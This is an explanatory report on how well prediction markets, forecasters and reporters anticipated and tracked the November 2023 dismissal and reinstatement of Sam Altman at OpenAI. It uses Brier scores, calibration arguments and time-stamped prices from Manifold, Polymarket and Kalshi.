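# How well public speculation and prediction markets tracked sudden crises at AI companies

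## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and how can outside forecasts of it be judged?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave almost no reason in its short public statement. By the following Tuesday night, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

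During those days, people with no access to the company bet on how the dispute would end and argued about what had caused it. Much of what they were guessing at has since become public, so their guesses can be checked. Some of it came out under oath in May 2026, when a jury heard testimony about the dismissal in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company's leaders. Checking the guesses matters beyond OpenAI because AI developers do much of their most consequential work in private. If traders, forecasters and journalists can tell from outside that something has gone wrong, they can warn the public without any need for legislation; otherwise, the public will need another source of warnings.

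### The board and its powers

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion. By 2019 its leaders had realised that the computing they needed would cost far more than donors were likely to give, so they created a for-profit subsidiary and capped its investors' returns, at first at 100 times their stake. The nonprofit kept control. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explained in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit wholly owned a small company, which was both general partner of the for-profit partnership and manager of the operating company in which Microsoft held a minority share. Whoever controlled the nonprofit's board therefore controlled the companies beneath it. OpenAI warned investors in the operating company's agreement that it might never make a profit, and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit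 of a donation".

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and no vote on who sat there. Shareholders at an ordinary company can vote directors out. OpenAI's investors could not, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* while the dispute was still running. Microsoft did have cruder leverage, because it supplied the computing on which OpenAI ran and had reportedly handed over only a fraction of the promised cash.

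The rules for removing someone were simple. Under bylaws from January 2016, which The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes, a majority of directors could add or remove board members. The departures of Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left six people on the board by November 2023. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* lists them:

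- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of the company and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

A majority of the six-member board required four votes, and the last four people on the list supplied them. If the three departed directors had still been on the board, a majority would have required five. OpenAI has since changed its structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints and can replace the for-profit company's directors, but the nonprofit's board now has eleven members.

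### Five days in November

Around noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving. The board said it had concluded after a review that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him, but it gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as an employee. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

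*Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected Saturday's anonymously sourced stories as they appeared. The Verge reported that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and let a 5pm deadline pass. The New York Times reported that Altman and Brockman were pitching a new company to investors. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or the company's safety practices. That night another executive, Jason Kwon, told staff the company was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return.

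On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, while Murati and other executives pressed the board to reinstate them and step down. The talks collapsed that evening, and news reports conflicted. Bloomberg reported that Murati was working to rehire Altman. Minutes later, The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would replace Murati as interim chief executive (Robison, 2023, *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*). Around midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Later on Monday, Fortune (2023) wrote that the saga had "seemed to wrap" at that point.

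The crisis lasted another two days. On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Axios' *OpenAI's drama has two likely endings. Microsoft will like either one* (2023) put the count at roughly 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or about 97% of the company. A Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) had 747 by the end of the day. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the signatories claimed that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now posted that he deeply regretted his part in it.

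The other three directors held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether employees would really quit. Shear promised an investigation into Altman's exit. Reuters quoted unnamed sources as saying that the board had also approached the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger and becoming OpenAI's chief executive. RTÉ's *Timeline* includes this report.

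The agreement came at about 10pm Pacific time on Tuesday, November 21, according to Tech Brew (2023). It was already Wednesday in New York, so accounts differ on the date. Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. The agreement was "in principle", with terms still to settle, according to Good Morning America's *4 days from fired to re-hired* (2023). OpenAI formally reinstated Altman as chief executive on November 29, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor also announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that a board committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened.

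### How a prediction market works

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Usually, a "yes" contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a "no" contract does the reverse. The price of a "yes" contract is an implied probability, so a price of 10 cents means a 10% chance.

Traders' incentives link a contract's price to the event's probability. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance and sees the contract at 10 cents expects to gain 20 cents on each one, so she buys. Her buying pushes the price up until she no longer thinks the contract is underpriced, or until she runs out of money or willingness to risk more. Anyone who thinks the price is too high can bet against the event. Most exchanges match the two sides through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell.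 Smaller markets often use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and raises it a little after every purchase.

A market price is only an approximate forecast. Fees and the cost of tying up money until the contract pays keep traders from correcting small errors. In a thinly traded market, one eager buyer can move the price a long way. Prices can also be out of date. If the last trade was six hours ago, the price doesn't reflect any news since then, which is a serious problem when events move as quickly as they did at OpenAI that week.

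The next step is resolution, which means deciding under a contract's written rules which outcome occurred. This often takes judgment. A hypothetical contract that paid out if Altman was "chief executive of OpenAI" by November 24 could have resolved as "yes" or "no" depending on its wording, because OpenAI had announced his return by then but made it official only on the 29th. A contract on who would be the next chief executive would have needed a rule on whether interim appointments counted, since OpenAI made two of them in three days. Sources can also disagree on dates. RTÉ's timeline puts Shear's appointment and the Microsoft offer on November 20, while Good Morning America's puts both on the 19th, most likely because of the time difference between newsrooms in Dublin and the United States.

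Four sites matter most for the forecasts of AI companies' troubles, and they differ in what people stake and in who settles the question.

| Site | What participants put up | Who writes the questions | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money, in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency | The company | Anyone may propose an outcome; holders of a separate crypto token vote on disputes |
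| Kalshi | US dollars | The company, under US federal regulation | The company, under published contract rules |
| Manifold | Mostly play money, a site currency called mana | Any user | Usually the user who wrote the question, with moderators as a backstop |
| Metaculus | Nothing; people enter probabilities and earn scores | Users and staff, with review before publication | Staff |

Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a single figure that gives more weight to recent entries. Nobody trades on the site, so nobody can profit by correcting that figure, although people often quote it as if it were a market price.

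Cash gives people a reason to do research and to bet against a popular error, but it also rewards anyone who already knows the answer. Play money is a weaker incentive, though regular users do care about their standing. In a sudden crisis, speed may be the more practical difference. A Manifold user can open a question on any subject, in any wording, within minutes of a headline, while a regulated exchange has to draft rules that will hold up in a dispute over real money. Early and unusual questions, including those about motive, therefore tend to appear on play-money sites with looser resolution rules.

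### Foreseeing a crisis, following it and explaining it

Judging whether outsiders got a crisis right involves three separate tasks: anticipation (foreseeing the crisis before it breaks), outcome tracking (forecasting how it will end once it has broken), and explanation (identifying its cause). Each task requires different information, and in November 2023 that information was found in different places.

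Before noon on the 17th, very few people knew that a dismissal was coming. The chairman of the board did not know, and neither did the company's largest investor. An outsider could have worked out from published documents that the directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and might have put a modest probability on a chief executive leaving in any given year, but would have had no similar basis for predicting the date.

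By Saturday, the parties were bargaining through the press, executives' memos were leaking within hours, and Altman was posting hints on social media. By Monday, it was public knowledge that nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. A trader could use these facts to forecast Altman's return without knowing why he had been dismissed.

Knowing the cause of the dismissal didn't help much in predicting its outcome. The directors knew their own reasons better than anyone, and in the statement announcing the dismissal they wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition". Four days later they had agreed to reverse the dismissal. If the people with the best explanation could misjudge the outcome that badly, a correct forecast can't be evidence that the forecaster understood the cause.

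Explanation is also the hardest of the three to judge. Whether Altman was chief executive on a given date is a public fact, but no such fact can settle a "why" market, which is a market on the reason for an event. Several reasons can be true together, the people involved may disagree about their own motives, and the evidence may take years to surface. Whoever resolves the question has to decide when to stop waiting and which account to believe. In this case, some of the directors did not testify in court until two and a half years after the event.

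### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure for a single probability forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a dismissed chief executive will be back within a week, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the executive returns in that time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecast that adds no information.

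Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and so best, when p = q. Raising the number to look bold, or moving it towards 50% to look prudent, makes the expected score worse. Some of any bad score is luck, because even a forecaster who has the odds exactly right should expect a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 when the true chance is 70%.

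A good score on one event therefore proves little about the forecaster. People usually want to know whether they can take her probabilities at face value, which depends on her calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If she is calibrated and gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen, give or take three or so. If twenty happen, she is probably not calibrated. But if she says 10% once and the event happens, nobody can tell whether her forecast was wrong or this was the one time in ten. Altman's return is a single event, so although it favours a forecaster who had said 90% over one who had said 10% by a factor of nine to one, it cannot show that either was calibrated.

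Adding more contracts on the same crisis doesn't solve the problem. Whether Altman would return, whether the directors would resign and whether Shear would last the month all depended on the same agreement on Tuesday night, so twenty such contracts are closer to one observation than to twenty. Judging calibration requires many separate events, and there have so far been too few dismissals of chief executives at AI companies to provide them.

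A forecast also has to be judged against what was known when it was made. On Sunday evening, when Kwon's memo and the reports about Murati were circulating, it was reasonable to give Altman a high probability of returning. By midnight, Shear had been appointed and Altman was apparently going to Microsoft, so a low probability was reasonable. The outcome makes the first forecast look better than the second, though the same careful person could have made both. On Monday, Nadella, who was as close to the negotiations as anyone outside OpenAI, said he could not say who would be running the company the next morning. Anyone who announced 99% in either direction that afternoon was claiming to know more than he did, even if they turned out to be right on Wednesday.

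Outsiders could not see some of the relevant evidence at the time. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from the days of Altman's removal that came out in the 2026 trial. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." GeekWire reported on another exhibit, a message thread from the same month in which Altman and Microsoft's leaders discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board. Either exchange would have been valuable to a trader that week, but only the participants could read them, so it would be unfair to mark an outsider down for not taking them into account.

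The allowance for what outsiders could not know has limits, because much was public. The board's legal independence and OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computing were on record before the crisis began, and the staff letter was public by Monday night. A forecaster who gave those facts no weight made a poor forecast, even if it scored well. The fairest test compares a time-stamped forecast with what the press had reported by that hour and with what other people were predicting from the same reports. Traded prices suit this test well because exchanges log the time of every trade. Commentary suits it much less well, because a pundit who wrote that Altman "could well return" gave no probability to score and can claim to have been right either way.

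## Did anyone outside see the dismissal coming?

At least one prediction market on Altman's job was running before he was dismissed on November 17. It opened on Manifold in September, and on Manifold's own site the price was flat until the day of the dismissal, when it collapsed. Scott Alexander discussed the market in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), where an embedded chart appeared to show the probability declining gradually from October to late November. A gradual decline would have suggested that word was leaking out, but Alexander attributed the difference to a bug in the embedded chart.

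Alexander described the line as flat but didn't give its level. The description fits Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, a market on whether Altman would hold the job at the end of 2024. It had 633 traders, many of whom presumably arrived after the news. One of them recorded buying "yes" at 11%, apparently while Altman was out, so the price on November 16 must have been a good deal higher, though the exact figure is uncertain. The flat line is still some evidence that no well-informed person was selling steadily in early November, since one such seller could probably have pushed down the price in a play-money market.

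This contract was badly suited to anticipating a dismissal, whatever its price. It would still resolve as "yes" if Altman left and came back before the end of 2024, as he did. Anyone who had learned of the plan in early November, bet on "no" and held on to the end would have lost. A price of 80% on the eve of the dismissal would have given an excellent Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, even though the forecast missed the crisis.

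On the other three sites, the contracts that drew attention that week opened only after the news. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) dates from November 18. Polymarket's contracts on Altman appeared over the weekend, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). Trading in Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) began at 4:45pm Eastern time on Monday, three days after the announcement. People can't bet on a question until someone thinks of it, and few people were asking whether OpenAI's board would remove its chief executive.

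OpenAI had no publicly traded shares whose price might have shown whether investors expected the dismissal. The closest substitute was probably Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency tied to Altman's eyeball-scanning venture. Weiss (2023), in *Worldcoin’s price seesaws*, described its price swinging with each new development after the news broke. Because these swings were a reaction to the crisis, they are not evidence that anyone had foreseen it.

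### The preparation that outsiders could not see

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified in May 2026 to spending that year collecting evidence, while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he spent it thinking about his concerns. Bloomberg's version is more consistent with Sutskever's testimony from the previous October, when he objected to the word "planning" because removal hadn't been feasible. He said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman.

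After the departures of 2023, Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who asked him for screenshots. Reuters reported that he produced a 52-page document and that most of its screenshots came from Murati, with whom he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". In video testimony covered by Newsday (2026), Toner called Sutskever's approach to her a starting point for the decision to remove Altman.

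According to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the four directors talked secretly for months and decided to act only in November. They voted in a 15-minute video call on the afternoon of November 16 and were telling Altman by noon the next day. For most of the year in which Sutskever had wanted Altman gone, there was no date for anyone to discover. Once the board set one, outsiders had less than a day to learn of it before the board acted.

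The directors worked hard to prevent a leak. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, drawing on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Sutskever and Murati sending evidence to sympathetic directors with Gmail's self-destructing email function. Sutskever later explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would have found a way to make them disappear. The other directors also feared that Altman would rally his network against them. The only people who knew of the plan seem to have been the four directors, Murati, and an outside lawyer who advised them to say little in public. Some employees had complained to the board about Altman, but their complaints do not show that they knew the board was about to dismiss him.

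Altman joined the noon call from a hotel in Las Vegas, expecting to meet Sutskever alone, and found the three independent directors there too. Minutes before the public announcement, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who sent someone to get Nadella out of a meeting. Nadella told the jury in 2026 that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal and was "pretty surprised, to say the least", according to Courthouse News and The Wealth Advisor. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and dealt constantly with its executives, so it had at least as much reason as any trader on Manifold to look for signs of trouble, and far better access.

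Many of these details took weeks to come out, and some took years. The Japan Times (2023) ran the New York Times account on December 11, more than three weeks after the dismissal. Sutskever gave his sworn deposition in October 2025, and the jury heard the trial testimony in May 2026.

### What a careful reader could have noticed

The best public clue was the shrinking board. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #12* that five of the nine directors had been loyal to Altman, not counting Sutskever, and that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. Altman had also said publicly more than once that the board could fire him and that this was important. Someone who knew the bylaws and kept track of the resignations could have worked out that Altman's position was weaker in the autumn of 2023 than at the start of the year.

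That reader would still have had trouble identifying four votes to remove Altman. Three of the six remaining directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were founders who worked at the company full time. An outsider would naturally have guessed that the board would split three to three at worst, which is not enough to remove anyone. Sutskever had even officiated at Brockman's wedding, held in OpenAI's office in 2019. The dismissal depended on Sutskever changing sides, and he had told almost nobody about his change of mind.

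*Decoding Intentions*, a paper Toner and her co-authors published in October 2023, was another clue. It praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Sitting directors rarely criticise their own company's best-known launch in print, and a reader could fairly have concluded that the board was unhappy. But the quarrel that followed was private. Altman telephoned Toner to complain and then emailed executives to say he had reprimanded her. An outsider who noticed the paper might sensibly have bet on Toner leaving rather than Altman. Sutskever has testified that he at one point expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave.

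Anyone following OpenAI also knew that its people had long disagreed about safety and about how fast to build and release AI systems. Musk had left the board in 2018, and seven former leaders of the company had formed Anthropic. But the disagreement had lasted for years without the board dismissing a chief executive, so it gave no reason to expect a dismissal in November 2023 in particular.

In hindsight, it is easy to remember these clues and forget the ones that pointed the other way. Altman had toured 21 cities and met heads of government that year. On November 6, eleven days before the dismissal, he and Murati appeared together at OpenAI's first developer conference, and nothing there would have suggested to a spectator that she had been supplying screenshots for a case against him. A fair test would take every company with a depleted board, an outspoken director and an argument about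 strategy, and count how many dismissed their chief executive within the year, but nobody has a good count for AI companies. A careful reader could have justified raising the odds of Altman leaving within a year, perhaps doubling them, but not calling a dismissal likely.

### From a yearly chance to a weekly one

Even a well-judged increase would have given almost no warning of the date. Suppose a forecaster thinks a chief executive has a chance *a* of leaving within a year, and has no reason to expect one week more than another. If the weekly chance is *w*, the executive stays for all 52 weeks with probability (1 − *w*)^52, which must equal 1 − *a*, so *w* = 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/52). A 20% yearly chance therefore gives a weekly chance of about 0.43%.

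| Chance of leaving within a year | Chance in any one week | Roughly one week in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20% | 494 |
| 20% | 0.43% | 234 |
| 50% | 1.3% | 76 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 23 |

A forecaster who raised her estimate of the executive leaving within a year from 20% to 50% because of the public clues would have looked alarmist in October 2023. She would still have put the chance of a departure in the week of November 17 at about one in 76. To reach even 10% for a given week by raising the yearly estimate alone, she would have had to be 99.6% certain that the executive would be gone within the year. A useful warning about a particular week requires evidence about timing, such as knowledge of a scheduled vote.

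The same arithmetic helps interpret Manifold's flat line. A trader who put Altman's chance of leaving at 20% a year, and ignored the possibility of a return, would have thought 75% a fair price in mid-September for a contract running to the end of 2024. By November 16, after two months without a departure, the fair price would have risen only to 78%. A steady price is therefore consistent with traders seeing a substantial risk and learning nothing new about it, so it doesn't show that they thought Altman was safe.

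Brier scores wouldn't separate a worried forecaster from a complacent one. Suppose three people make weekly forecasts for a year in which the dismissal happens once. The one who says 0% every week averages 0.0192, the one who says 0.43% averages 0.0191, and the one who says 1.3% averages 0.0189. Lower scores are better, so the most worried forecaster does best, but the margin is far too small to mean anything after one event.

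### Whether the traders made a mistake

Traders missed a large event, but the low probability they gave it seems mostly defensible, because about six people held the decisive information and were deliberately hiding it. Altman and Nadella were both surprised, and it would be odd to hold strangers on a play-money site to a higher standard.

The reply doesn't justify every possible price, though, because the clues about the board were public. If the Manifold contract stood at about 80% on November 16, traders were allowing for roughly an 18% chance of departure per year, which looks reasonable for a chief executive who had lost three allies on a board that could remove him with four votes. If it stood at 97%, they were allowing for less than 3% a year, which would have been overconfident given the public facts at the time, even if the dismissal had never happened.

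Excusing the traders also means accepting that their price was useless as an alarm, and this may be hard to fix for this sort of event. The directors kept their plan secret because they thought Altman could defeat it if he found out, and a sudden fall in a public market on his job could have alerted him. If someone in the circle had talked and traders had acted on it, Altman might have had time to rally his supporters and stop the vote. The traders would then have appeared wrong even though they had correctly detected the plan.

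## How well did prices follow whether Altman would return?

During the first day, forecasters mostly thought Altman would not return. A blogger who summarised Manifold's markets less than 24 hours after the news wrote that he would probably not be back within a year. Murati was the favourite for permanent chief executive, and forecasters thought Altman would most likely found another company. These forecasts were wrong, but reasonable given what people knew. The board had just put Murati in charge, and news of talks about bringing Altman back was only starting to emerge.

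On Saturday The Information reported that Altman was discussing a return, that the directors would have to leave if he came back, and that his alternative was a new venture. A comment posted after such reports began gave Manifold's probabilities as 50% for a return and 38% for a new AI company. Altman returned and started no rival company, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.14. The 50% forecast was no better than a coin flip, but the probability had moved a long way toward the correct outcome.

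Manifold's older market, on whether Altman would be chief executive at the end of 2024, rose and fell with the same events. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander identified four on its chart: the firing, a first plan to reinstate Altman, the collapse of that plan, and a second plan that worked.

### From 10 cents to 98

The best-documented cash contract was Polymarket's "Sam back as CEO of OpenAI". It paid out if Altman resumed his role by the end of December 31, 2023, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trading records. By the time it closed, 225 traders had made 1,710 transactions worth about $367,000. Its prices during the crisis come from news stories that quoted them, so most of the times below are approximate.

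"Yes" was at 10 cents in CoinDesk's first story, published at 7:44am on Monday, November 20. CoinDesk wrote that "yes" had "flipped" on Sunday when Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment, so it had presumably been above 50 cents before that. The story gives no time zone for its publication time, but it is probably UTC, which CoinDesk uses for its updates. That would be 2:44am Eastern, which is consistent with the story not mentioning the Microsoft offer that Nadella announced at around 3am Eastern.

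*Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) appeared almost exactly a day later, when the price was 55 cents. CoinDesk reported that in between, "yes" had touched 18 cents by midday on Monday, then climbed to 50 and hovered between 48 and 53 through the afternoon.

Kalshi's contract covers the rest of the crisis. It paid out if OpenAI announced Altman as its next permanent chief executive by the end of 2024, and Kalshi reports total trading of $72,692. Kalshi's own account of the price, in *But can they predict which board members will survive the coming purge?*, is promotional. However, it fits the prices that Gutierrez and O'Malley independently quoted that Tuesday in their newsletter, *Betting on Sam Altman*, which were 59% in the morning and 78% in the late afternoon.

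| Eastern time | Exchange | "Yes" price | Brier score | What the public knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, about 2:45am | Polymarket | 10¢ | 0.81 | The board had appointed Shear |
| Monday, by midday | Polymarket | 18¢ | 0.67 | Microsoft had offered Altman a job |
| Monday afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53¢ | 0.27–0.22 | Most of the staff were threatening to leave |
| Monday evening | Kalshi | about 60¢ | 0.16 | As above |
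| Tuesday, about 2:30am | Polymarket | 55¢ | 0.20 | Bloomberg had reported intensive negotiations |
| Tuesday morning | Kalshi | 59¢ | 0.17 | As above |
| Tuesday afternoon, peak | Kalshi | 88¢ | 0.01 | Investors and staff were still pressing the board |
| Tuesday, close of trading | Kalshi | 76¢ | 0.06 | No agreement yet |
| Wednesday, about 3:30am | Polymarket | about 98¢ | 0.00 | OpenAI had announced the agreement |

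The last price, about 98 cents, is inferred from CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement*, which reported that one trader had bought at an average of 46 cents and was up 114%.

Traders were not paid as soon as the news broke. On Wednesday morning, nobody had yet posted a resolution to UMA, the system Polymarket uses to settle its contracts. Earlier in 2023, a dispute over whether searchers had "found" the Titan submersible had gone to a vote of UMA's token holders, so traders had some reason to worry about wording. Here the wording did not matter, because the agreement and the formal reinstatement both came well before the contract's year-end deadline.

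### What the scores can and cannot show

Polymarket's price of 10 cents scored 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for an uninformed guess of 50%. Its price of 55 cents scored 0.20, slightly better than that guess. Those two readings average 0.51, much worse than the average of about 0.10 for the four Kalshi readings in the table. Most of the difference comes from when people were trading. Kalshi opened its contract only late on Monday afternoon, after the worst of the slump on Polymarket and after the staff revolt had become public.

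Trading on Kalshi began three days into the crisis, and a price of 60 cents implied a 40% chance that Altman would not get the job. Kalshi therefore exaggerated when it said that his return was "already a foregone conclusion" for its traders, who had been bullish "from the start".

Final forecasts were even closer to the outcome, but they are weak evidence of what forecasters believed on Monday, because forecasters could presumably keep updating after the agreement. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* drew 179 forecasters and ended at 99%. Metaculus' *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023), which opened on Monday, drew 59 and ended at 93%. Both resolved "yes".

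Trading volume has the same problem, because it includes late trades that add no information. A few hours after the announcement, CoinDesk counted a little over $275,000 in bets on Altman's return. Struct's final figure was $367,000. If both counted the same way, about a quarter of the trading happened after the answer was known. Late on, one buyer spent about $5,290 on "yes" at 99.9 cents to make about $5.

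There is a decent case that 10 cents was too low, even without knowing the outcome. The contract had six weeks left to run, and the board had already named two interim chief executives in three days. The Information had reported that Tiger Global was part of an investor group pushing for Altman's reinstatement, and that Sequoia Capital was encouraging Microsoft to help. Someone who weighed all this at 3am on Monday might have put the chance at 20% or 25%. That forecast would still have scored badly, at 0.64 or 0.56, and a single event can't prove that it was better than 10%.

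CoinDesk's word "bipolar" suggests a different complaint, that traders overreacted to each headline. Large swings are not a mistake in themselves, but there is a limit to how much a well-judged price should move on average. Suppose the price is always the best estimate given the news so far. Nobody can then predict its next change, so the variances of the successive changes add up to the variance of the final outcome. For a price that starts at *p* and ends at 0 or 1, that variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Starting from 50 cents on Sunday, the squared changes should therefore total 0.25 on average. The reported Polymarket path, from 50 to 10, 18, 50, 55 and finally 100 cents, gives

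0.16 + 0.006 + 0.102 + 0.003 + 0.203 ≈ 0.47.

This is nearly twice the average, which is weak evidence of overreaction. The 50-cent starting point is a guess, reporters tend to quote highs and lows, and a single path can be well above the average by chance.

### Shear's week

Traders priced the same dispute less well when they bet on Altman's replacement. A smaller Polymarket contract paid out if Shear remained chief executive through Sunday, November 26. Its price fell as low as 32 cents during Monday's trading but was 68 cents early on Tuesday, when "Sam back" was at 55 cents. Shear did not stay through Sunday, so the price had moved in the wrong direction, and its squared error had risen from 0.10 to 0.46.

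The two prices were also hard to reconcile. If Shear had a 68% chance of lasting through the 26th, Altman had at most a 32% chance of being back by then. At least 23 points of the 55% would have to come from a return between November 27 and the end of December. Traders may have expected the fight to last that long. But a trader who doubted it could have bought "no" on both contracts for 77 cents and collected at least a dollar unless Altman came back in that window. This opportunity suggests that too few people were watching the Shear contract to keep its price consistent with the other. CoinDesk described the Shear contract as having much less liquidity, and it eventually drew 114 traders and $93,000, according to Struct.

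In a still smaller contract, on whether Altman would rejoin the board by November 30, one trade was even stranger. A buyer paid 23 cents for "yes" when the trades immediately before and after were at a tenth of a cent, according to records on Struct. A reporter who checked the price at that moment would have quoted a 23% chance, when the neighboring trades implied 0.1%. This can easily happen in a market with 47 traders.

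### Did prices move before the news?

For most of the crisis, the price seems not to have moved before news reports came out. This timing is the best test of whether the price gave the public new information, though a price that only follows the news is still convenient.

The price fell on Sunday when Bloomberg reported Shear's appointment. Robison's story on the appointment was published at 11:55pm Eastern, and the 10-cent quote came about three hours later. Monday's recovery from 18 cents to 50 roughly coincided with the spread of the staff letter. By 1:56pm Eastern, Fortune was reporting that most of the company was ready to follow Altman to Microsoft. The records are too coarse to show whether the letter or the recovery came first. If the letter was circulating well before midday, traders were slow to see what it meant. The price last moved that day late in the day, US time, as Bloomberg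 published its story on the negotiations.

On Tuesday, Kalshi's price rose from 59 cents in the morning to a peak of 88 in the afternoon, and no report with a known time explains the rise. This is the best candidate for a case where the price rose before the news, but the later fall counts against it. The price was down to 76 cents by the close of trading, the last quotation before OpenAI announced the deal at about 1am Eastern, and traders who knew an agreement was near would have been buying at 76. They may have stayed out, however, because Kalshi's rules barred anyone with material non-public information from trading. The market was also so small that a few determined buyers could have caused the rise.

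The big winners on Polymarket don't seem to have predicted Altman's return when the price was lowest, either. The larger of the two that CoinDesk described, a self-described China-based crypto investor, had paid an average of 65 cents and put in about $30,000, roughly a tenth of all the money bet by then. The other had paid an average of 46 cents. Those averages could include some cheap early purchases, but neither can have bought mainly at 10 or 18 cents. A user trading under the name Ilya Sutskever held the largest remaining "no" position and had lost about $10,000.

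On Manifold, one trader asked in an undated comment why the price was so high and whether there was news. Another joked that betting a little play money on "no" would reveal who the OpenAI insiders were. These comments show how a price could alert someone who hadn't been reading the news that hour, which is useful even when the price moves after the press reports. They don't establish that insiders were trading.

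### Compared with the reporters

Reporters with sources in the talks produced most of the information that traders were using, including some that a price on Altman's return could not provide. The Information reported on Saturday that a return would require the directors who had fired Altman to leave, which a trader could not have learned from a 50% price on Manifold. The report was mostly right, as the agreement three days later removed three of those four directors.

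Reporters did worse when they summarized the situation. On Monday Fortune (2023) wrote that "it became clear" OpenAI wouldn't allow Altman to return, and CNN (2023) wrote that Microsoft's hiring of Altman had "ended days of speculation" about a return. CNN's story included that day's closing share price, so it appeared after 4pm Eastern. By then, Polymarket traders had been treating the question as roughly even for some time. The Polymarket price was the better guide on this point, since Altman's return was announced on Wednesday.

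But another Fortune article, published at 11:39am Eastern on Monday, correctly observed that the apparent ending left many wealthy people as big losers, "which also probably means this ain't over yet". "Yes" touched 18 cents around that time, and anyone persuaded by the argument could have bought then and sold for nearly three times as much that afternoon. The writer gave no probability, so the remark has no Brier score, but its reasoning from public facts was sound, and traders were underusing it.

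Articles also change after publication, which makes them harder to check than prices. *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (Mollman, 2023) is marked 4:42pm Eastern on Sunday, more than two days before the reinstatement it describes. The web address preserves the original version, in which reinstatement "could be soon". A later reader might think Fortune had predicted the reinstatement.

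### Microsoft's shares and Worldcoin

Investors had far more money in Microsoft's shares than in any prediction market. The shares fell 1.7% on Friday, November 17, and rose 2.05% on Monday to a record close, from $369.85 to $377.44 according to Databoks. Investors may have been reacting to the dismissal and then to Nadella's offer to Altman, but the price changes alone don't establish this.

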